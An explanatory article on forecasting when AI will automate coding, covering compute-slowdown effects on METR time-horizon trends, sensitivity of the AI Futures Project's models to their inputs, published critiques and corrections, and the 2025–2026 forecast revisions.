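In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) report that OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at almost the same rate as its models' time horizons up to 2025. Any two quantities that grow steadily will look related, so the researchers used a model to argue that growth in compute causes growth in horizons.

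The model assumes that the horizon depends only on effective compute, the product of training compute C and software efficiency S. Software efficiency follows the same kind of equation as in the AI Futures Model, but with experiment compute, E, as the only input:

growth rate of S ∝ E^λ / S^b

Here λ measures how much extra experiment compute helps, and b is again the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, S settles at a growth rate λ/b times that of E. If S grew more slowly than that, the fraction would rise and software progress would speed up, and if it grew faster, the fraction would fall. The horizon then grows at

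growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + λ/b × growth of E)

where γ is the strength of the horizon's response to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. They take λ/b to be about 0.95 at OpenAI.

If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate. If compute's growth rate halves, compute takes twice as long to double, so fourfold annual growth becomes twofold. The horizon also takes twice as long to double, so a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

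### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model predicts that, if training methods stay fixed, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 can be used to test this because each family contains models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Whitfill and colleagues ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

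With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger ones short of data. Adjusting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

This supports the link between training compute and horizons, but it doesn't test whether software progress depends on experiment compute. The historical data can't show that either, because compute growth never slowed sharply in the period they cover. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive.

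The model also leaves out research staff. When Whitfill and colleagues added OpenAI's human workforce, which had grown 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Hiring could plausibly slow too, because the same investment pays for staff and chips. The reduction would then be close to 50%.

AI labour could make a larger difference. Under the same estimates, if compute was initially growing 3.3-fold a year, the effective workforce would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to make up for the lost compute growth. AI would therefore have to multiply the work done by each researcher about 3.4-fold every year. Anthropic employees' self-reported speedups rose from 4x to 12x within six months, which would be more than enough, but the reported figures are probably much too high.

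Whitfill and colleagues assume that there will be no software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without more chips. If one does begin, their forecast applies only until then.

### Where the seven-year delay comes from

The researchers estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. These imply that compute will grow at close to the old trend until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the plain trend.

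The 80% milestone is delayed more because more of the progress towards it falls after the slowdown. If a fraction f of the old growth rate remains,

delay = time left on the old trend when the slowdown starts × (1/f − 1)

On a seven-month trend, the usual fivefold gap puts the 80% horizon about 16 months behind the 50% horizon. Those 16 months of progress add three years to the delay, which implies an f of about 0.3 and compute growth of only about 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar improves at about that rate, so the projection resembles what would happen if a company stopped increasing its spending and gained compute only from better chips. Whitfill and colleagues call their scenario primarily illustrative.

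An appendix covers the case where the benefit of extra compute shrinks as models get larger. In that case, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven. The best models had already reached that horizon by autumn 2026, earlier than even the plain seven-month trend predicted.

Faster compute growth doesn't fully explain the drop in the horizon's doubling time from seven months to under four. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, an increase in compute growth from 3.3-fold to fourfold a year would shorten the doubling time only to six months. Reinforcement learning or AI's help with research could account for the rest, but both weaken the case for using a fixed ratio between compute growth and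 horizon growth.

The faster pace also removes most of the seven-year delay. At 3.6 months per doubling, the best models' 80% horizon would reach one month in early 2028, around when the projected slowdown begins.

### Why AI 2027's median did not move

Lifland and Jurkovic also expected growth to slow. They described the schedule in their benchmarks-and-gaps model, where compute growth halves from 2029 because investment becomes harder to increase. From about 2028, the human-driven part of software progress halves too. If AI assistance has raised the pace of software progress to m times the unassisted pace, the new pace is

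√(m/2 × (m − 1/2))

This is a compromise between assuming that AI multiplies whatever people contribute and assuming that it adds a separate contribution. Without AI assistance, m is 1 and the pace halves, but when m is 4, the pace falls by only about a third.

In May 2025, Lifland revised the schedules for labour and compute. Neither revision changed the median of the time-horizon-extension model. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the labour revision moved the median four months later and the compute revision moved it two months later, although simulation noise alone could shift a median by a month or two.

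A slowdown can delay only the runs that haven't reached the milestone when it starts. The April horizon model had a median of August 2027, so more than half of its runs reached the milestone before 2028. Slower growth from 2028 on could delay the remaining runs without changing that median. The benchmarks-and-gaps median was December 2028, so the same slowdown could move it.

In the worked case, the April schedule moves the date from spring 2031 to early 2034 with constant doublings and no AI assistance. With the AI assistance that Lifland and Jurkovic intended, the date moves only from early 2029 to summer 2029, because less of the work remains and AI does more of it.

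The project's later forecasts were more sensitive to a slowdown. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* predicts a superhuman coder later than the project's earlier forecast did, and attributes about one year of the difference to slower projected growth in compute and staff. With median inputs, the model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. METR's simpler model also keeps its initial growth rate for compute only until 2029.

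Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) applied the same correction to the AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found in February that progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. At that pace, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They later raised the estimated pace to about 75%.

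### How fast is compute growing now?

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Most of this growth has come from higher spending, with training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Total computing power at the leading companies has also grown quickly. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company's total would grow 3.4-fold a year until December 2027, somewhat below Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI.

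Leading AI companies' compute is growing partly because they are taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled. If two companies together started with 20% of the world's stock and quadrupled their compute each year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and roughly 80% after five. Their growth must therefore soon slow towards that of the whole industry. Growth in the total computing power of newly sold chips has also slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year now.

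The table shows how the worked case would change if compute grew more slowly than fourfold a year and growth in the horizon slowed in proportion. It leaves out AI-assisted research.

| Annual compute growth after the slowdown | Constant doublings, slowdown from 2029 | Constant doublings, slowdown from 2028 | d = 0.92, slowdown from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (no slowdown) | spring 2031 | spring 2031 | autumn 2028 |
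| 3× | late 2031 | early 2032 | late 2028 |
| 2.5× | mid-2032 | end of 2032 | early 2029 |
| 2× | mid-2033 | mid-2034 | spring 2029 |
| 1.5× | autumn 2036 | spring 2039 | spring 2030 |

It is reasonable to expect growth of 2.5-fold to threefold once the leading companies can no longer increase their share. Growth at that rate delays the constant case by less than two years. The much longer delays in the last row occur only if spending almost stops rising.

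Spending could still level off. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies run out of spare chips to take over, continued fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success.

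Construction times may also slow growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about six months, but building a new chip factory takes four to five years. On that estimate, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster would be delayed from about 2030 to about 2035. Epoch AI also found that training runs have been getting 1.4 times as long each year and will reach nine months, the longest worthwhile length, by around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless companies added chips faster.

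Spending doesn't show a slowdown yet. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025, while the lead-time argument started from 2.2-fold growth. But plans depend on revenue, and in October AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cited a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Current evidence therefore supports slower growth from around 2028 or 2029, but gives little indication of how abrupt the change will be.

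The size of the largest training run is a poor guide to how fast AI companies' compute is growing. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5 in the year after its February 2025 release, though they were very uncertain. Even so, horizons grew rapidly that year. Companies were still adding compute for experiments and other training, so a forecaster who looked only at the largest run would have wrongly expected horizon growth to slow.

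### A deliberate slowdown

All these schedules describe companies that want to grow as fast as money and construction allow. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. The April 2025 forecast excluded government and self-imposed slowdowns, large catastrophes and significant supply-chain disruptions. The November 2026 forecast also excludes deliberate slowdowns, and in the same post Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause.

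An overall probability has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of reaching a milestone by some date assuming no slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 48% (0.6 × 0.8).

In late 2026 AI companies began to discuss such limits publicly. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan replied for Anthropic in December that he was eager to work on shared measures.

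A pause's effect on the date would depend on what stopped. If research, training and chip purchases all stopped for a year, the pause would delay every later milestone by about a year. If companies stopped only large training runs, they could keep improving their methods and adding chips, then recover some of the lost time when training resumed.

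## Which assumption moves the date most when all are varied?

Which assumption moves the date most depends on the values chosen for the others. The table shows how many months the horizon takes to grow from 15 minutes to each of two thresholds. The first, 240 hours, is close to Jurkovic's estimate of what a superhuman coder requires, and the second, 20,000 hours, is Lifland's figure of ten working years. The calculation leaves out AI-assisted research.

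| Present doubling time | d | 240 hours | 20,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 40 | 65 |
| 7 months | 1 | 69 | 114 |
| 4 months | 0.9 | 26 | 33 |
| 7 months | 0.9 | 45 | 57 |

If doublings take a constant time, raising the required horizon from 240 to 20,000 hours adds 25 months at the faster pace and 45 at the slower one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the same increase adds only 7 or 12 months. The choice of threshold therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects exponential growth than to one who expects strongly superexponential growth, for whom an error by a factor of 80 moves the date by about a year at most.

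The doubling time multiplies every entry, so raising it from four months to seven always makes the wait 1.75 times as long. The effect of d grows with the number of doublings. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 makes the wait about 1.5 times as long for the lower threshold and twice as long for the higher one. The doubling time therefore matters more than d if the required horizon is below about 2,200 hours, a little over one working year, and less if it is above that.

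Slower growth in computing power affects only the later dates. Suppose horizons grew half as fast from the start of 2029. Counting from March 2025, four of the eight forecasts reach the milestone before then, so they would not change, but the longest wait would rise from 114 months to 182.

The April 2025 simulations showed the same pattern. Lifland and Jurkovic both got a median of 2027 from the time-horizon-extension model, although Lifland's central threshold was 80 times Jurkovic's. Their estimates differed more in the late tail, where most runs have constant or lengthening doubling times. Lifland's 80% interval ended in 2039 and Jurkovic's in 2033. The medians matched partly because Lifland also expected more help from AI and thought shrinking doubling times slightly more likely.

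### How wide is the range for each input?

The grid compares fixed pairs of values, but forecasters are much less certain about some inputs than others. The next table accounts for this in the worked case of 16.3 doublings by moving one input at a time across the 80% range that Lifland gave for it in April 2025.

| Input | Range | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 2.5 to 9 months | 41 to 147 |
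| Required horizon | 1 month to 1,200 years | 42 to 104 |
| d | 0.9 to 1 | 37 to 73 |
| d, including the chance of harder doublings | 0.9 to 1.1 | 37 to 168 |
| Extra time to meet the speed and cost conditions | 0.5 to 30 months | 74 to 103 |
| Research speedup multiplier at the milestone | 2.5 to 40 | 37 to 59 |
| Lead of internal models over public ones | 0.25 to 6 months | 67 to 73 |

The row for the research speedup uses the formula Lifland intended, while the other rows assume no AI assistance. Lifland gave a d of 1.1 only a 10% chance. Without that case, the doubling time has by far the largest effect, followed by the required horizon.

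That order reflects what forecasters knew in early 2025. The interval on METR's October 2026 fit narrows the range in the first row to between 56 and 85 months. That interval covers only statistical error, but on current evidence the required horizon and d are now larger sources of uncertainty than the doubling time.

Widening an assumption's range can also move the median, even if its central value stays the same, so a forecaster who adds uncertainty to be cautious can end up with an earlier median. If only d varies, with Lifland's odds for each value, the median wait in the worked case is 73 months. If the starting doubling time also varies over Lifland's range, the median falls to about 57 months. Doubling times shrink in almost half of the runs, and most of those runs finish early. The median therefore falls if just a few of the runs with constant doubling times finish early too, and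 some do when the starting doubling time varies widely.

### Removing each source of acceleration

In the May 2025 update to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, Lifland compared runs of the full model with runs that removed each of its two sources of superexponential growth separately, and then both. The two sources are doublings that get easier on their own and the research speedup from AI. Lifland also compared runs in which doublings started getting easier immediately with runs in which they never did.

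Lifland published these comparisons as probability curves. In reply to titotal's June critique, Lifland and Kokotajlo said the updated models gave a 25 to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. They added that anyone very confident that doublings would not get easier on their own should give a significantly lower chance, but still more than 10%. titotal ran the April version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model with Lifland's inputs and found that removing the research speedup made the median four years later.

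A similar test on the worked case uses a multiplier that rises to 8.5:

| Doubling times without AI help | No research speedup | With research speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 73 months | 48 months |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 37 months | 24 months |

With both sources of acceleration, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the same month as in the AI 2027 scenario. With neither, it arrives four years later.

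The research speedup and easier doublings each save fewer months when the other is present. The research speedup saves 25 months if doubling times are otherwise constant, but only 13 if doublings also get easier. Easier doublings save 36 months without the research speedup and 24 with it. Measured separately, the two savings add up to about 62 months, but the combined saving is only 49. The number of months a forecaster attributes to one assumption is therefore valid only for a particular set of other assumptions.

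### Seven changes in May 2025

Lifland's update also measured how much each change to the models moved their median dates. Peter Johnson had suggested or inspired all seven.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Better modelling of diminishing returns to software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| A chance of easier doublings that rises with the horizon | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
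| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | 3 months later | 2 months later |
| Raising software's central share from 50% to 55% | 1 month earlier | 3 months earlier |
| New schedule for growth in research staff | no change | 4 months later |
| New schedule for growth in compute | no change | 2 months later |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings get easier | 1 month later | 1 month later |

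The individual effects add up to 21 months for the first model and 13 for the second, but the medians moved by 18 and 15. Noise from running only 5,000 simulations per test could explain part of the difference, but the changes also interact.

A change to the model's structure moved the date by far the most. The original model made software improvements too easy to sustain, and varying the required horizon or the doubling time over any range could not have revealed this. A forecaster who varies only the listed inputs can therefore miss the assumption that matters most.

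The second change had opposite effects on the two models because they begin counting doublings at different horizons. Lifland had originally used the same chance of easier doublings in both. The new schedule lowered that chance at short horizons, where the time-horizon-extension model starts, and raised it at long ones, where the benchmarks-and-gaps model starts.

How far the date moves also depends on the summary statistic. In the time-horizon-extension model, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029, but the most likely year moved only from 2026 to 2027. The late end of the 80% interval, which matters to anyone planning for the possibility of a long wait, moved by 13 years, from 2039 to 2052.

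### Johnson's and titotal's objections

Johnson argued that the assumption that doublings get easier almost determined the April model's forecast. With d at 0.9 and Lifland's range of doubling times, the horizon becomes infinite after 25 to 90 months. Runs with this assumption made up 40 to 45% of the total and gave early dates, so they largely set the median. The other inputs mainly affected the later runs.

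The research speedup shortened the wait further, but Johnson objected that it didn't account for whether companies had enough chips for their experiments. Johnson also suspected that the forecasters had counted the same evidence twice. If AI was already speeding up research, that could explain why METR's trend had steepened. In that case, the steeper trend would not be evidence that doublings were also getting easier on their own.

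Lifland initially replied that the medians in Johnson's tests ranged from 2027 to 2035, too wide a range to show that the inputs made no difference. After looking at tests that started from extremely short horizons, Lifland agreed that the model behaved unreasonably in those cases. Lifland also accepted that the write-up should have given more prominence to easier doublings, but still thought the model should include both sources of acceleration. Lifland and Johnson did not agree on everything when they discussed it on a call, but Lifland adopted several changes from the exchange.

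In a critique published in June, titotal went further and questioned whether anyone should rely on such a model at all. The critique focused mainly on the curve's shape, its insensitivity to the starting horizon, its poor backcast and the fact that other curves fitted the data equally well. In titotal's view, nine or more parameters were far too many for METR's 11 data points, and the details made guesswork look rigorous. The AI Futures Project agreed that simpler models are better if all else is equal. But it said that its forecasters would have adjusted a simpler model by intuition for whatever it left out, and that putting those adjustments into the model made them easier to inspect.

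The first stage of the benchmarks-and-gaps model forecast when AI would master RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-curve to the best scores so far and assumed it would level off at about 2.0. They counted a score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve, as mastery. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 in either direction changed the date by only about half a year, but titotal pointed out that a ceiling below 1.5 would mean AI never mastered the tasks. The forecast therefore depended on the assumption that AI could score well above the best human.

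The fitted curve put mastery in 2026, but the simulations did not use it directly. Each forecaster instead entered a range based on judgement. Jurkovic's 80% range ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in January 2031. The AI Futures Project defended both the guess about the ceiling and the use of judgement, but agreed that the write-up had been unclear. It also largely accepted that the stage served no purpose, and said it had left the stage in because of time pressure.

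### What the forecasters conceded

The AI Futures Project thanked titotal for finding the interpolation error and showing that the forecasters should have paid more attention to individual runs and backcasts. It also accepted that the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps model fit together badly and that one argument for superexponential growth was wrong.

That argument concerned the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, which had shrunk. The forecasters had treated this as a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards, but titotal showed that it implied the opposite. Suppose a company finishes one model in January and releases it in August, then finishes a second the following January and releases it in February. The release dates are six months apart, but the improvement took twelve months, so a chart of release dates would make recent progress look twice as fast as it was.

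The forecasters gave no ground on the central issue, and continued to give substantial weight to doublings that get easier on their own.

Another dispute concerned a chart the project published with AI 2027. Its curve was supposed to show each doubling taking 15% less time than the last, but it did not come from the timelines model, which used 10%. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, had cited new METR results close to the curve as evidence for the forecast. After titotal objected, the AI Futures Project said it should have used a run from the timelines model or labelled the chart more clearly. It later also found an error in the code that generated the curve.

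In its defence, the project pointed out that the published curve rose faster in 2025 than a typical run of the model. The new results would therefore have been above the model's prediction and would have looked like stronger evidence for an early date. That is correct, but as the project acknowledged, a few months of results are mostly evidence about the present doubling time. They are weak evidence about whether doublings are getting easier, which was the claim in dispute.

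The AI Futures Project reports that the corrections together moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon-extension model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid Johnson and titotal $500 each for finding mistakes.

Of those 27 months, 18 came from the May update and nine from fixing the interpolation error. Better modelling of diminishing returns accounted for about 13 of the 18. Both that change and the interpolation fix affected how the model turned AI's help into faster progress, so this part of the model accounted for around 22 of the 27 months. Changes to the assumption that doublings get easier, which both critics had attacked most, contributed about six. That contribution was small because the forecasters kept the assumption. Even so, with every April input at its median, switching from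 shrinking to constant doubling times moves the date by 20 months.

### Is a flawed forecast still useful?

The two sides also disagreed about what people should do with a forecast this uncertain. The physicist titotal thought that a model needs strong theoretical support or a good match with existing data before people base important decisions on it, and that this one had neither. The critique offered no alternative forecast because titotal expected that any replacement would also be unreliable and would encourage overconfidence. Instead, titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

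The AI Futures Project replied that people cannot avoid making decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives. Lifland's example was someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot up front and pays off over a whole career. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will arrive before they graduate might reasonably still go, but someone who refuses to consider the question is in effect assuming that such AI is far away. The project also compared its work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armed forces prepare even though nobody expects the games to predict how a war would unfold.

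The forecasters agreed that plans should allow for extreme uncertainty, but argued that this advice is hard to follow without probabilities. If someone spreads their probability of arrival evenly over the next thousand years, they give it a 1% chance of happening within ten years. Giving even a little weight to the expectations of researchers at AI companies would make that chance much higher and could justify quite different plans.

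In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi, who was in neither camp, was grateful for the substance of titotal's critique but objected to its headline, which called the model "bad".

The practical defence works for decisions that depend only on whether an early date is a serious possibility. A 30% chance of a superhuman coder within three years would justify much of the same preparation as a 55% chance. The defence works less well for decisions that depend on the median, because correcting the model moved the median by more than two years. The project described such corrections as normal and cited Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier forecast that had influenced its own. Fixing some key estimates in that model moved its median from about 2040 to about 2030. This makes the AI 2027 forecasts look no more careless than others in the field, but it also suggests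 that any new model's median will probably move by years once critics examine it.

### The December 2025 revision

The AI Futures Model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the April 2025 forecast had. The range depends on which version of the old model is used for comparison. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the new model's median inputs gave a superhuman coder in December 2031. That was about three and a quarter years later than the old model with constant doubling times, and almost five years later than the version with shrinking ones. The post breaks down the five-year difference:

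| Cause | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates for various inputs, mainly the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and research staff | 1 year |
| Treating experiment compute as an input to software progress | 1 year |

Three of the five years therefore came from changing how the model represents research, to account for diminishing returns, smaller early speedups and the need for chips to run experiments. New measurements of AI mattered much less. The 80% horizon had grown more slowly than the forecasters expected, which accounted for only 0.6 years. According to the post, better modelling changed the forecasters' views more than new evidence did.

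The project's earlier corrections to the old model had already moved its median to November 2029, and part of the revision repeated those corrections. The rest of the revision added roughly two more years. The figure is approximate because it comes from comparing the median of many simulations with the result of a single run that used median inputs.

These totals measure the change from the old model to the new one, so they do not rank the assumptions within the new model. The research speedup moved the forecast most in the revision because the forecasters had corrected it most. In Kokotajlo's test of the new model, setting d to 1 delayed the automated coder by as much as the whole revision had delayed the superhuman coder.

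The forecasters then adjusted the model's results by judgement. Lifland moved the median date for the automated coder about a year and a half later, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model did not represent separately. Kokotajlo added one year. Lifland had reason to choose a later date because the benchmarks-and-gaps model had a median of December 2028 in April 2025, when Lifland's overall median was 2030, and by December 2025 the later date looked closer to the truth. These adjustments were as large as the effects of several inputs, and they are based on the forecasters' experience that their models tend to give dates that are too early.

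### The April 2026 revision

The next revision instead moved the dates earlier, mainly because of new measurements. In its first quarterly update of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The forecasters had switched to METR's enlarged task suite, which showed a steeper trend. They had also added results for three new models that continued that trend: Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

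Kokotajlo lowered two important inputs, the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The change in doubling time was based on the data and a closer analysis of earlier results. Kokotajlo shortened the required horizon as a judgement, after being impressed by Opus 4.6.

The formula for shrinking doubling times can separate the two effects. Suppose the count starts in February 2026, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with an 80% horizon of about one hour, and d is 0.92. The wait in months is then:

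| Present doubling time | Three-year threshold | One-year threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 45 | 41 |
| 4 months | 32 | 30 |

The old inputs give late 2029 and the new ones August 2028, close to Kokotajlo's published medians. The match is partly luck, because this calculation leaves out both AI-assisted research and slower growth in compute. Still, the calculation suggests that the shorter doubling time was responsible for most of the change. Shortening the doubling time moves the date 11 or 12 months earlier, while cutting the threshold by two thirds moves it only about three months. If doubling times were constant, the lower threshold would move the date six to nine months earlier.

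Lifland's doubling time fell less than Kokotajlo's, from 5.5 months to 4.5, but Lifland's median moved at least as much. If a wait of almost six years shrank in proportion to the doubling time, it would be only about 13 months shorter. The larger shift is plausible because reaching the milestone earlier also avoids more of the expected slowdown in compute and hiring, so changing one assumption can reduce the effect of another.

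The evidence for faster growth was real but noisy. According to Cotra, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On METR's central estimates, the 50% horizon rose from about five hours to 12, which implies a doubling time of about two months. At the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, the horizon had not grown. In January Cotra had given only a 20% chance that the best horizon would still be below about 15 hours at the end of the year, so 12 hours in February was surprisingly high. But one result could not establish a new doubling time. METR's fit for all leading models since 2023 is a better basis for the revision, and Kokotajlo's four months was closer to that fit.

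The AI Futures Project also had evidence from outside METR's tests. It noted that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers the project respected at AI companies still expected automated research even sooner than it did. The project gave their view only a little weight, because many other researchers expected automated research later.

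The AI 2027 scenario offers another rough check. Its superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 ran at 65% of the scenario's pace, and at that rate the coder would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028. The date depends on how they combined the scenario's predictions. Averaging over categories of prediction gave a pace of 58 to 66%, averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Those paces put the coder's arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028, if the later, faster part of the scenario falls behind by the same proportion as its first year.

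The next update, in August, changed the forecasts only slightly. Before November, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. METR's estimate of the speedup from AI then led Lifland and colleagues to expect it in 2027. This part of the forecast had caused the largest delays in 2025, but now it brought the date forward.

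## Do forecasts that avoid the horizon threshold agree?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used three methods to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. Two of them don't use a horizon threshold, and all three gave similar dates. METR's simpler model, by Thomas Kwa, also avoids horizons but puts the automation of 99% of AI research in 2032. Much of that gap comes from different assumptions about how fast AI's help will grow.

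### Extrapolating coding uplift

The project added the new methods because forecasters could not settle either the required horizon or the doubling difficulty factor, d. It prefers the method that extrapolates coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift at milestone − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

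Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months for (uplift − 1), and an uplift of 20x when the automated coder arrives. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. These estimates therefore imply that the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

Kokotajlo's estimate of 2x for present uplift is a compromise between METR's low experimental estimates and the much higher figures reported by Anthropic's employees. His doubling time also starts from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Subtracting 1 from each gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, which is a 12-fold increase, or a doubling every two months. Part of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Lifland and colleagues correct for this and get a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo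 used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think uplift is growing more slowly.

Exaggeration in the surveys affects the doubling time less than the present uplift. If employees always report twice the true gain, (uplift − 1) is double its true value in both surveys, but the growth rate between them is still correct. The estimated doubling time is too short only if the exaggeration grew between the surveys.

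The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Change | Doublings | Months | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2× | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4× | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| Milestone at 10× | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
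| Milestone at 32× | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The milestone now matters least. The forecasters consider the full AI Futures Model's median of 32x slightly too high, but even cutting it to 10x moves the date by only nine months. By contrast, Lifland's April 2025 range for the required horizon covered almost 14 doublings.

This forecast replaces uncertainty about the horizon threshold with uncertainty about the current uplift. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, so METR's estimates of 1.04x and 1.2x become 0.04 and 0.2, which are 2.3 doublings apart, or almost a year. At 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the forecast puts the automated coder in spring 2030.

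A pilot study checks the doubling time without relying on self-reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast, and (uplift − 1) has doubled 1.8 times. Less than ten months separate the two models, so each doubling took under six months. If Opus 4.6 instead made people three times as fast, the doubling time could be almost nine months. The study covers only one task, on which progress is easy to check, but its result is compatible with Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months.

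### The revenue anchor

The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. They relate revenue to capability rather than to time so that the forecast can account for a slowdown in data-centre construction or a burst of AI-assisted research.

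Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a company reaches ten times its present revenue in 15 months and 100 times in 31. If a forecaster is unsure which multiple corresponds to the milestone, the date is therefore uncertain by more than a year. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, and neither shows how well its AI can program.

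Kokotajlo guessed the inputs to the horizon, uplift and revenue methods without working out what they implied. He was struck that the methods gave nearly the same date, and became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is encouraging about one step of the forecast, estimating how much effective compute an automated coder requires. But the AI Futures Model then uses the same projections of chips, staff and AI assistance for all three methods to calculate when a company will reach that level. If those projections are too optimistic, all three dates are too early.

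The same people also chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. But Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

### The August forecasts

After weighting the three methods and adjusting the result by judgement, Lifland and colleagues published these dates for the automated coder:

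| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

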